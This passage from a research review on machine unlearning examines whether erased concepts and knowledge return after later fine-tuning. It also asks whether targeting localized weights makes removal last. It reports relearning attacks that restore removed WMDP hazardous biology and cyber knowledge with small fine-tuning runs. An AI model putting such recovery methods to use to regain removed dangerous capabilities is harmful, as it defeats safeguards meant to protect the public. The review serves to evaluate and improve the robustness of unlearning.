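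The separate check may also explain part of the increase. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to give fluent answers to general requests, which moves its output away from uniform. The check would then stop replacing the model's replies with refusals, even if little else had changed. The success rate comes from a classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe, so it doesn't show that the replies were accurate enough to help an attacker.

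### Erased concepts in image generators

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, gave an early systematic account of "concept resurgence", the return of removed content after harmless updates. They used seven methods to erase celebrities, objects, a fictional character and unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used image generator. Then they fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on images from the same general category that didn't include the erased concepts. For celebrities, they used 250 images of ten other famous people.

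The table shows the share of generated images in which an automatic classifier found the erased concept, before and after the fine-tuning. For celebrities, the classifier's accuracy on the original model's images was above 99% in earlier work.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| SDD | 56% → 97% | 0% → 36% | Removal broke the model |
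| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 100% | 32% → 88% |
| SHS | 8% → 89% | 40% → 100% | 40% → 85% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

SHS and SalUn are the two methods that score the weights and train the most influential ones. The celebrities came back almost completely after both. SalUn's results for objects and unsafe content are weak evidence about durability because it removed so little of either. SHS is more informative because it cut celebrity recognition to 8%. Fine-tuning on other people's faces then raised recognition back to 89%, so choosing weights by their influence on the content did not protect that removal.

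UCE held up best on celebrities. Almost no erased celebrity returned, even when Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned every weight afterwards. UCE uses a formula, rather than gradient updates, to change weights in the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to the image. After the edit, a celebrity's name produces the signal for something more general, such as "a person". But UCE hardly reduced unsafe content at all, possibly because unsafe content doesn't depend on any single word, so its stability in the last column isn't evidence that a successful removal lasted.

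Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the fine-tuning data as seemingly unrelated to the erased concepts. For celebrities, though, the training and test prompts both had the form "A portrait of [name]", and that kind of similarity restored the names in TOFU. The researchers also generated the training images instead of collecting photographs. If the original model produced them, training on them would partly return the unlearned model to its original behaviour. Fine-tuning on real photographs of landscapes would be a stricter test.

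More training brought back more of the erased content. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, the classifier recognized the erased celebrity in 12% of generated images after 20 steps on 250 training images, and in 16% after 1,000 steps on 50 training images. This percentage rose with both the number of steps and the number of training images. Erasing more concepts at once increased the return of erased content for ESD but had no clear effect on the other six methods.

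In rare cases, a prompt for something else produced the erased concept. For example, after MACE erased cars and the model was fine-tuned, a prompt for an airplane produced a car. Such cases occurred in fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts with every method, and never with SHS, SalUn or EraseDiff. A test that uses only prompts for the erased concept would miss them.

### Alternating learning and unlearning

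*An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith, 2025) studied image classifiers that learn tasks one after another and receive removal requests in between. One experiment split 200 image classes into 20 tasks of ten classes each, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The model kept a small memory of examples from earlier tasks and deleted a task's examples when asked to unlearn it.

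Adhikari and colleagues followed one task through a long sequence of requests. Accuracy on that task fell several times before it was removed, because removing other tasks damaged it too. After the task was removed, accuracy on it partly recovered as the model learned several more tasks, even though the memory no longer held any of its examples. This happened with every standard method except SCRUB, which had already ruined the model. The researchers attribute the recovery to later tasks that resembled the removed one and so improved features that both could use.

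Their averages across tasks are weaker evidence. They define relapse as

P = |accuracy right after the removal − accuracy at the end|,

which counts a further fall in the same way as a recovery. For a method called BadTeacher, relapse on the CIFAR-100 images averaged 23.6 points, but the final accuracy on removed tasks was only 14.6%. Accuracy cannot rise by more than its final value, so falls must account for part of that relapse.

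SalUn's final accuracy on the removed tasks was 44.9% on the same images, with an average relapse of 9.2 points. Its accuracy right after the removal must therefore have averaged at least 35.7%, so most of the final score was accuracy that had never been removed. SSD, which shrinks the weights most important to a task, ended at 10.0%, exactly chance, but it left the model with only 43% accuracy on the tasks it was supposed to keep, compared with 67% for SalUn. Neither localized method both removed the tasks and preserved the others.

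Adhikari and colleagues propose a different design, UnCLe, in which a second network generates separate weights for each task. To unlearn a task, they train the second network to produce random noise in place of that task's weights. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed at 10.0% on removed tasks and averaged 63% on retained tasks.

### Training on part of the forget set

The experiments described so far kept the removed content out of the later training, apart from the Harry Potter passages. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, deliberately included some of it. They unlearned the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material with a dozen methods, then fine-tuned most of the resulting models on 50 documents from the forget set. They went through the documents five times in batches of four, for about 65 updates. The test shows what someone who wants the content back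 could do with little effort, but it overstates how much a routine update would restore.

The table below shows the biology results for Llama 3.1 8B. The original model scored 69.8% on biology and 65.7% on general knowledge. All the methods in the table trained LoRA's small added matrices in every layer, so none restricted the change to located components.

| Method | Biology after removal | Biology after 50 documents | General knowledge after removal |
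|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 60.8% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% |

Adaptive RMU looked best before the attack because it lowered the biology score almost to the level of guessing and kept most of the model's general knowledge. The attack then raised its biology score the most, by 42 points. DPO's score rose by only 6 points, but DPO had lowered it by only 6. All five methods that left the model usable ended within about a point of the original score, so the amount that came back depended on how much each method had removed.

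After unlearning with RMU, the model regained correct answers to about 465 of the 1,273 biology questions. It is unlikely to have learned that many answers from fifty documents, so it probably still had most of the knowledge. Results for Zephyr-7B were similar. RMU lowered its average score on biology and cybersecurity from 54.6% to 26.5%, and the attack raised it back to 54.2%.

Further training did not always restore all the removed content. On Zephyr, NPO removed 12.8 points, of which 9.2 (72%) returned. Ataee and Triantafillou tried only one strength of attack, so a longer one might have recovered the rest. Most of the methods hardly changed Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, so its small recoveries can't be used to judge durability.

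### Reversible forgetting, irreversible forgetting and damage

The last three rows of the previous table look durable, but those models had also lost their general knowledge and were close to guessing on everything. Xu and colleagues therefore ask both whether the forgetting is reversible and whether the model kept its other abilities. A good removal is irreversible and leaves other abilities intact, and no row of the table meets both conditions.

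Ataee and Triantafillou looked for signs inside the network that would identify these cases before any attack. Their main measure, CoFi, starts from the squared gradient of each weight, averaged over a set of texts:

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)².

A large F means that small changes to the weight strongly affect how well the model predicts those texts. CoFi is the magnitude of the change in the full list of F values during unlearning, as a percentage of the list's original magnitude. CHess is calculated the same way from second derivatives of the loss, which describe how sharply it curves.

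They compute CoFi on the forget set, on closely related material that the model should keep, and on general text. For RMU on Llama 3.1, the changes were 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2%, respectively. For gradient ascent, they were 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%. A large change on general text suggests that a low score comes from damage to the model. RMU was the only method on this model whose change was larger on the forget set than on the related material, but the gap was about one percentage point, within the measurement error for the related material. RMU's removal was still almost completely reversed.

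CoFi on the forget set also correlated with later recovery, at 0.76 among the eight methods that did not wreck the model, three of which had barely changed it. Ataee and Triantafillou take this as a sign that CoFi contains information that a simple accuracy test lacks. However, in their own figures for these eight methods, the accuracy lost during removal correlates even more strongly with the accuracy later regained, at above 0.99. For example, DPO had the largest CoFi change of the eight, at 7.6%, but it lost little accuracy during removal and regained little afterward.

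A badly damaged model can still hold the removed content. Gradient ascent also damaged Zephyr, lowering its general-knowledge score almost to chance, but training on the 50 documents restored 16.5 points on the hazardous questions, a little over half of what it had lost. "Irreversible" also means only that a particular amount of training failed to bring the content back.

### What sets the rate of return

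A standard approximation shows how training on one dataset affects the loss on another. If L is the loss on the removed content, a single fine-tuning step changes it by about

ΔL ≈ −η × ‖g‖ × ‖g′‖ × cos φ.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the removed content, g′ is the gradient on the new data, φ is the angle between them, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. When the two gradients point in similar directions, cos φ is positive, and training on the new data also lowers the loss on the removed content.

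Yoon and colleagues measured this cosine in their unlearned TOFU models. After each of the three removal methods, it was much higher for the syntactic set than for the topical one, and the syntactic set also restored more names. But the cosine covers whole answers, and most words in an answer belong to the shared opening, so much of the alignment may come from the opening. That would still be enough to restore the names if the model could still produce them once it had the opening, as the test with a supplied opening suggests.

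The size of g also matters. If p is the probability of an answer and the loss is −log p, training pushes up the answer's raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) in proportion to 1 − p. An answer at 90% gets a push of 0.1, and one suppressed to 1% gets 0.99. Further training may therefore push a heavily suppressed answer back strongly, if the model still has the components that produce it.

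The number of steps and the learning rate determine how far the model moves along that path. Yoon and colleagues report that LoRA brought back the names faster than training every weight, and suggest that training only a few weights makes recovery easier. But they used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for full training. LoRA normally needs a higher rate, but a fiftyfold difference makes it hard to tell whether the names returned faster because fewer weights were trained or because the learning rate was higher.

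Suriyakumar and colleagues tried to derive the return mathematically for a very simple image generator. A matrix W receives a noisy picture

x = √α × x₀ + √(1 − α) × ε

and has to predict the noise ε, where x₀ is the clean picture and α sets how much of it remains. The erased concept is a set of directions C, and a perfect removal makes W's output zero in those directions. They prove that the fine-tuning gradient in C is at least 2√(1 − α) × √γ, where γ measures the overlap between C and the directions of the fine-tuning gradients. They conclude that any overlap brings back some of the concept.

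The bound holds, but it doesn't show that overlap is the cause. In this model, the exact gradient is

2(WΣ − √(1 − α) × I),

where Σ describes how the noisy pictures vary and I is the identity matrix. After a perfect removal, the first term is zero in C. The second term remains, and it doesn't depend on the fine-tuning pictures at all. The gradient in C would be just as large if the new pictures had nothing in common with the erased concept. What training restores at first is the ability to predict noise in those directions, which is not the same as knowledge of a celebrity's face. A second bound concerns the size of the resulting change, which is larger where the loss curves less, so a small gradient can still move the weights a long way.

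None of these studies followed unlearning with reinforcement learning or with long continued pretraining on new text. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave long sequences of updates as an open question. Removed content may return at a different rate under reinforcement learning, because it trains the model on answers the model itself produces. If the model never produces the removed answer, training cannot reward it, and the answer can return only as a side effect of other changes.

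## Does choosing the right components make removal last?

Suriyakumar and colleagues erased celebrities from an image generator by changing weights chosen for their influence on the content, but the celebrities still returned. They may have chosen the wrong weights, because influence on the output is only an estimate of where content is stored. Removal might last longer if it targeted the true location.

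Researchers disagree about whether choosing the right components makes removal last, partly because they test two different claims. Some test whether it improves the result right after unlearning, with more content forgotten and less damage to the model. Others test whether less of the content returns after further training. Most of the tightly controlled experiments address the first claim, and most of the experiments that train the model further have weaker controls.

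### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already knew. Then they used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, and scored each edit as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

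where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised it as far as it could go.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in these scores, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits this model by default, the facts with the strongest traces were slightly harder to edit.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of it probably came from failures at the last layer. But tracing also predicted little when Hase and colleagues tested three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Across all these combinations, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

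Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Such an edit would leave the fact in the model, just as unit C in the earlier example cancelled the output of A and B but left both intact. An edit in the wrong place could therefore score well at time 1 and still be easy to undo. Hase and colleagues did not train the edited models further, so their results don't show whether this happens.

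### The layers that look up a fact

Guo and colleagues trained their edited models further. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and a set of 1,567 athletes who play football, baseball or basketball. To find the layers that look up an athlete's sport, they trained a probe on the activations at each layer and chose the layers over which the probes' accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. To edit the models, they trained only the MLPs in those layers.

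They compared this location with those selected by causal tracing and attribution patching, which score components by their effect on the output. Those methods mostly selected later MLP layers, although causal tracing also selected some early ones, especially in Gemma-2-9B. All the selections had the same number of trainable weights.

Guo and colleagues then trained the selected components so that the models named a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. On the prompt used in training, the edits worked about equally well whichever components were trained. When they retrained the models on the correct sports of half the athletes, models edited in the components chosen by causal tracing recovered the correct sport for up to 63% of the other half, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers.

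The gap is large, but each test covered only 8 or 32 athletes, and the retraining lasted 20 iterations. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so a result of 20% suggests that the model was still giving the false answers it had learned. That would mean the edit had survived, but not necessarily that the true answers were gone.

Guo and colleagues report in their appendix that less selective edits, which trained the whole model, all the MLP layers or a random selection of components, gave results "competitive" with editing the lookup layers. The experiment is good evidence that causal tracing chose a bad place to edit. It is much weaker evidence that finding the right place works better than not localizing at all, because a random selection uses no information about where the facts are. The output-based methods may have done badly because they concentrated the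 edit in late components, whereas the broader selections also included early layers.

The probe results are similar. Guo and colleagues trained probes on unedited athletes and applied them to edited ones. After output-based edits, probes in the early layers still identified the true sport almost perfectly. After lookup edits, probes identified the true sport least often, and from the early layers on they predicted the false sport instead. Part of this difference is automatic, because activations depend only on earlier layers, so an edit in late layers cannot change what an early probe detects. The probes confirm that such an edit leaves the original information in the model. In Gemma-2-9B, however, the lookup edit again did about as well as training all the weights, all the MLPs or random MLPs.

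In a separate test, the models had to unlearn every basketball player and were given multiple-choice questions with four sports as options. They answered 11.0% correctly after training the lookup layers, 19.6% after training the whole model, 27.9% after training all the MLPs and 84.9% after using causal tracing. Training the lookup layers gave the lowest score, but the right answer was always basketball, so a model could score low just by avoiding that word. The random selection barely removed anything even on the original prompt, where the model still scored 95.2%. This may be because it used training settings tuned for causal tracing.

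The relearning test distinguished between the locations only when the edited athletes played different sports. In another task, Guo and colleagues took all the athletes in one sport and changed their sport to golf. Retraining on half of them completely restored the other half in every model, as expected, because a model can infer the shared answer from the examples. They also edited facts from CounterFact, a collection of unrelated statements, and no more than 7% returned, whichever location was edited. These facts were probably independent enough for the test, but the retraining run was so short that too few returned to rank the locations.

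### Planting knowledge in known weights

Nobody knows where a model stores knowledge it learned naturally, so when targeting a location doesn't help, a researcher can't tell whether the location was wrong or whether targeting the right one doesn't help. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, got around this by deciding where a model would store its knowledge. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with data about 1,200 invented people, including email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers.

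They divided the people into six groups and gave each group a mask, a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between masks. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers. For text about someone in group k, the training step was

θ ← θ − η(mₖ ⊙ g),

where g is the gradient, η is the learning rate and mₖ is the group's mask. Only that group's weights could learn the person's data, while ordinary text updated every weight. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorised enough of the data to be useful.

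Three groups formed the forget set, so a perfect localization method would pick out 15% of the eligible weights. Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how an unlearning method changed it, for instance by how much. They measured precision as the probability that a random weight inside the forget masks scores higher than a random weight outside them, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several scoring rules and reported the most favourable for each method.

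They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit edits MLP layers much as ROME does, with a projection that protects other facts. MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules where the forget and retain sets differ. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that can change any weight. The fourth method, an oracle, applies gradient difference only to the weights in the true forget masks. These are the results for email addresses:

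| Method | Precision, 1B / 7B | Address text still reproduced, 1B / 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 / 0.500 | 63.2% / 37.1% | +0.2 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 / 0.500 | 36.8% / 1.6% | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 / 0.512 | 17.7% / 9.8% | −28.8 points |
| Oracle | 0.915 / 0.911 | 1.6% / 1.6% | −1.5 points |

The existing methods could hardly have scored well on precision, because the masked weights are spread evenly through every matrix. Choosing the right layers or modules therefore doesn't identify which weights are in the mask. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision inside the modules that AlphaEdit and MemFlex had edited, and it was no better. But knowledge that a model stores during ordinary training may be less scattered, so a method that fails here could do better on it.

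SimNPO's slight edge over chance seems to come from a faint preference for weights that hold any planted data, not specifically the forgotten people's. In the 1B model, its precision was 0.515 for the forget masks alone and 0.519 when weights holding the retained people's data also counted as correct. If SimNPO had changed both sets of weights equally, a combined precision of 0.519 would imply about 0.516 for the forget masks alone, which is almost exactly what Boglioni and colleagues measured.

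### Bringing the planted data back

To test durability, Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, whose data the model had memorised and the unlearning had not targeted. They then counted how many of 100 forgotten people had details leak at least once in 200 prompting attempts. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the training data contained nothing about the forgotten people, so any details that returned must have survived the removal.

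For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting erases knowledge that other methods only hide.

Some of that ranking reflects how much each method had initially removed. AlphaEdit's 1B model still reproduced 63% of the address text before any further training, so its later leaks are unsurprising. MemFlex on the 7B model is a fairer comparison because it had suppressed the addresses as thoroughly as the oracle, yet it leaked more of them afterwards. SimNPO's resistance on the 7B model is harder to interpret because it had also lowered that model's MMLU score by 29 points.

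The advantage was also limited to some kinds of data. For phone and license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, and the 7B model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex. Overall, the 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model. Larger models may forget more securely, or the attack may have been too weak for them.

This further training was mild. Like the original instruction tuning, it trained only small matrices added to the last two layers. Those layers never held planted data, so any data that leaked must already have been in the signal reaching them. This is strong evidence that the data was hidden rather than removed in the models that leaked, but it gives little indication of what happens when a customer fine-tunes every layer, including the weights that the oracle changed.

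The study also lacks a random-mask control. The oracle differs from the other methods in both where it changes the model and the objective it uses. To separate the effects of these two differences, Boglioni and colleagues would have needed to run gradient difference on a random 15% of the weights and give that model the same later training.

### A true location with no advantage

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, did include that control. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and treated the value vectors in the MLP layers as the possible locations. Their experiment had three steps:

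1. They trained a model on the TOFU authors it was supposed to keep, updating all its weights.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and taught the model the remaining authors by training only those vectors.
3. They unlearned those authors twice from the same starting point, once by changing the true vectors and once by changing a different random 10%.

Lee and colleagues measured memorisation with extraction strength, which is 1 minus the smallest share of an answer that a model must be given to complete the rest correctly. If a model needs the first three words of a ten-word answer, its extraction strength is 0.7. Removing more of the forget set usually damages the retain set, so comparing methods at a single point can favour whichever one stopped earlier. The researchers therefore blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, plotted retention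 against forgetting for each blend, and measured the area under the curve.

With NPO, the area in Llama was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the random one. In OLMo, it was 0.639 for the true location and 0.638 for the random one. Adding three other objectives and a second measure gave 16 comparisons. The true location had the better average in nine of them, and no difference was statistically significant. With only five random seeds, this does not prove the locations equivalent, but any advantage must have been small.

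Existing localization methods did no better. On the same area measure in Llama, value vectors chosen by WAGLE scored 0.525 and random ones 0.529. WAGLE was designed to score individual weights, so Lee and colleagues also tested it that way. Again, it had no advantage over random choice.

One possible explanation is that the removal objectives penalise only the model's answers, so training can change the true vectors in an unhelpful way. To check this, Lee and colleagues trained the MLP outputs at every layer to match those of the model from step 1, which had never learned the forgotten authors. Changing the random vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as changing the true ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on a particular set of weights.

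This holds for time 1 but does not necessarily hold for time 2. When the removal changes only random vectors, the vectors that store what the model learned about the forgotten authors stay unchanged. The content is therefore still in the weights, and the random vectors can only cancel its effect.

A small calculation shows why that could matter later. Suppose that learning a fact added δ to one value vector, and that the vector's neuron fires with strength 0.8 on the relevant question. The fact then adds 0.8δ to the layer's output. A second neuron fires with strength 0.4 on the same question, so subtracting 2δ from its value vector cancels the fact:

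0.8δ − 0.4 × 2δ = 0.

Subtracting δ from the first vector would give the same output. Now suppose that unrelated fine-tuning changes the two strengths to 1.0 and 0.3. The cancelled version gives

1.0δ − 0.3 × 2δ = 0.4δ,

so half of the fact's original effect has returned. The version that corrected the first vector still gives zero, whatever the two strengths are. The two removals are identical at time 1 and different at time 2.

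Lee and colleagues stopped at time 1, so their experiment could not have detected this difference, and the calculation does not establish that it occurs in practice. A removal can also suppress content within the right vectors without reversing what training changed in them. In that case, choosing the right vectors would not provide this protection.

### Changing only the mask

SalUn selects weights by the size of their gradients on the forget set. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that selection matters by varying only the mask, the set of weights that unlearning can change. The researchers trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on collections with 10 and 100 classes, then used random labels to make it forget one class at a time. Three versions could change half the weights,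 chosen by SalUn's rule, at random, or by Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient. A fourth could change every weight.

With every one of these masks, the classifier stopped naming the forgotten class in the ten-class collection. To see whether it still represented the class internally, Habbati and colleagues averaged its features over five pictures of the class. They then checked how many other pictures of that class had features closer to this average than to the averages for other classes.

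| Weights trained | Forgotten-class pictures recovered |
|---|---|
| SalUn mask | 93.2% |
| Random mask | 93.9% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% |
| All weights | 93.6% |
| Model retrained without the class | 41.5% |

Habbati and colleagues set a margin of five percentage points in advance and showed statistically that the differences between masks fell within it. But compared with the original model's score of 94.3%, none of the masks had removed much of the internal representation. SalUn's choice of weights was no better than a random one here, though the result doesn't show how a correct choice would perform.

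They also used linear probes, and the results were similar across the masks. This similarity is weaker evidence, because the probes recovered 98.0% of the forgotten class after SalUn and 91.8% in the retrained model, and a five-point margin covers most of that 6.2-point difference.

The masks were similar because about 92% of the squared gradient was in the later parts of the network before any mask was applied, so each mask let through updates to much the same layers. SalUn's masks also depended very little on the class being forgotten. Masks for two different classes had a Jaccard index of 0.397, and a forget-class mask and a retain-set mask had an index of 0.395, compared with an average of about 0.33 for two random masks that each cover half the weights. The Fisher mask selected nearly the same weights as SalUn, with an index of 0.83, so it was hardly an independent alternative.

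Habbati and colleagues also froze the last block and the output layer and trained only the earlier weights. The classifier still almost never predicted the forgotten class. On the 100-class dataset, the five-picture test recovered 59.0% of the class, compared with about 25.5% for both SalUn and the retrained model. Changing the late layers had therefore made the SalUn model look properly retrained by this measure. But linear probes identified the class about equally well in both unlearned models, at 92.2% and 92.5%, so the late changes had rearranged the representation of the class without erasing it.

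Habbati and colleagues tried only one form of later training, a weak attack that retrained just the output layer on pictures of the retained classes. They did not expect it to make the classifier predict the forgotten class again. Their probes show what an attacker could recover at time 1, but not how much ordinary training would restore.

### Weights that later training rarely uses

A location might protect a removal for a reason that has little to do with where the content was stored. In a layer that computes y = Wx, the gradient for a single weight is

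∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) × xⱼ.

If input j is inactive on the new training data, xⱼ is zero, so this gradient is zero and does not change the weight. Removal should therefore survive fine-tuning on other data if it changes only weights whose inputs are active on the forget set and inactive elsewhere.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, turned this idea into a score. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the typical activations of input j on the forget and retain sets, they define

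Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × aⱼ/bⱼ and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × bⱼ/aⱼ.

A larger F means the weight matters more to the forget set, and a larger R means it matters more to the retain set. Their score, the forget-retain alignment gap, is the cosine similarity between F and the squared weight changes from unlearning, minus the cosine similarity between R and those squared changes. Computing it requires no further training.

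They compared the score with how much forgotten content returned after one pass of fine-tuning on the TOFU forget and retain sets together. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation was −0.78, so models with higher scores tended to relearn less. The total distance that the weights had moved was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.36. Without the models made with their own removal method, the correlations were −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for the distance.

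The correlation may come largely from the difference between two kinds of removal. Methods that prune weights to zero scored much higher than methods that spread small changes across the network, and Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the score barely distinguishes the second group of methods from one another. Pruning also moved the weights about a hundred times as far as the other methods did. The researchers' random control added noise to every MLP weight, so it doesn't show how well removal would last if a random few percent of weights were pruned.

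Their own removal method prunes weights with a high F and a low R. The table shows its results on a three-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model, averaged over three forget-set sizes. Utility combines several measures of what the model has kept, and the other columns give extraction strength on the forget set.

| Method | Utility after removal | After removal | After retain-set training | After training on both sets |
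|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.658 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 0.663 | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.664 | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 |
| Earlier pruning method | 0.589 | 0.187 | 0.299 | 0.443 |
| New pruning method | 0.555 | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.195 |

The new method held up best when later training included the forget set. When it did not, slightly less content returned with NPO, and the model stayed more useful. The argument about silent inputs implies the opposite pattern, because training on the forget set activates the inputs that were supposed to stay silent. In the smaller model, with one billion weights, the new method beat NPO in both cases at similar utility.

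The optimizer may explain why the protection is incomplete. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A weight whose gradient is 200 times smaller than its neighbour's can therefore move nearly as far if its gradients keep the same sign. Only inactive inputs give full protection, but the method selects inputs that are merely less active on the retain set.

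The result on pretrained knowledge is more encouraging. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, RMU lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 47.9%, but one pass of training on harmless data raised it to 55.2%. The new pruning method lowered accuracy to 42.9%, and it was 41.7% after the same training. But pruning also cut MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%, a large loss for removing less than half of the model's advantage over guessing on the cybersecurity questions.

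### Why the results differ

| Study | Origin of the content | Same objective in a random location | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Pretraining | Competitive with the lookup layers | 20 iterations on half the edited facts |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Planted in known weights | Not tested | Last two layers, on other people's data |
| Lee and colleagues | Planted in known vectors | No reliable difference | None |
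| Habbati and colleagues | Ordinary classifier training | Equivalent to SalUn | Output layer only, on retained classes |
| Chen, Hsieh and colleagues | Fine-tuning and pretraining | Not tested with pruning | One pass through the data |

Boglioni and Lee both planted their content and reached opposite conclusions, so artificial planting alone cannot explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues compared two locations under the same objective and found no advantage at time 1. Boglioni and colleagues found an advantage after further training, but they used a different objective for the oracle. The calculation with two value vectors shows one way both results could be correct.

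Only Guo and colleagues tested randomly selected components under later training that included some of the removed content, and these were competitive with the lookup layers. This is evidence against a large benefit from accurate localization, although the test was small and the retraining short. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues argue that localization helps more with factual knowledge, which they place mainly in MLP layers, than with skills. However, they too compared located and random components only at time 1.

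The benefit of knowing where knowledge is stored may also depend on how well the model separates different content. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that, with the same data and algorithms, models with less overlap between forgotten and retained knowledge gave better trade-offs under three unlearning algorithms. LACUNA's masks impose this kind of separation during training. Developers can also use it as a safeguard. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained this way took 350 fine-tuning steps to recover the removed knowledge, compared with 50 after RMU. An oracle's success on planted data may therefore overstate what accurate localization could achieve in a model trained without this constraint.

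None of these studies shows that a location accurate at time 0 is still accurate at time 2. Even LACUNA's masks describe only where the original training put the data, and later training can store it elsewhere. If a forgotten email address appeared in new training text and the update spread evenly over the eligible weights, about 15% of the changed weights would lie inside the old forget masks. A second removal using the same masks would miss the other 85%.

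## Can the target be found again as the model changes?

If later training can store content outside the old masks, the obvious remedy is to locate it again. Researchers have tested doing so directly during a removal, mostly in image generators. For models already in use, the evidence is less direct and comes from repeated removal requests and from tests of whether the locating tools still work on a changed model.

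### Scoring the weights at every step

Mansi and colleagues, who objected to SalUn's fixed mask, designed a removal method called TRuST that recomputes its mask after every update. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and changed only the cross-attention layers. Each step works as follows:

1. The model generates an image from a prompt that names the unwanted concept.
2. CLIP, a separate model that measures how well an image matches a text, scores the image against the prompt.
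3. The gradient of this score shows how strongly each cross-attention weight affects the match.
4. Weights whose absolute gradient is more than two standard deviations above the average go into the mask.
5. The removal objective changes only those weights, and the next step begins with the updated model.

Mansi and colleagues call the selected weights concept neurons. They report 15 with this threshold, 34 with a threshold of one standard deviation and 7 with three. These counts are very small for cross-attention layers, which contain millions of weights, so the code appears to score larger units, perhaps whole attention heads.

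The threshold depends on the average and standard deviation of the gradients. If the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a weight needs a gradient above 0.20 to qualify. If every gradient then halves, the threshold falls to 0.10 and the same weights qualify. The mask therefore selects the weights that matter most, but it doesn't shrink just because the concept is fading.

TRuST has two removal objectives. The first penalises the number of concept neurons. A count changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training presumably uses a smooth substitute. The second penalises how sensitive the model's noise predictions are to its weights. Both include a term that preserves the predictions for ordinary images.

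### How much does the set change?

The main evidence that the target moves is that the number of concept neurons SalUn's rule finds changes from one fine-tuning step to the next. The set of neurons must be changing too, but the count doesn't show by how much. If the count falls from 100 to 98, the two sets could share 98 neurons or none. SalUn's score also depends on randomly drawn noise, so two calculations on the same weights could give different counts. Repeating the calculation on unchanged weights would show how much of the variation comes from that noise.

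Mansi and colleagues also switched off the concept neurons without any fine-tuning. Switching off 23 of them removed Van Gogh's style but spoiled unrelated images. Switching off the 14 they had found for "dog" didn't stop the model from drawing dogs. They conclude that information about dogs is spread across the network, which is why they select neurons repeatedly.

This test supports recomputing the mask, but it isn't evidence that the content moved. Backup components can have low scores until the main ones weaken, as in the earlier example of two components that supply the same fact. A recomputed mask would then pick up the backups, even if the content had been in both places from the start.

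### What the recomputed mask contributes

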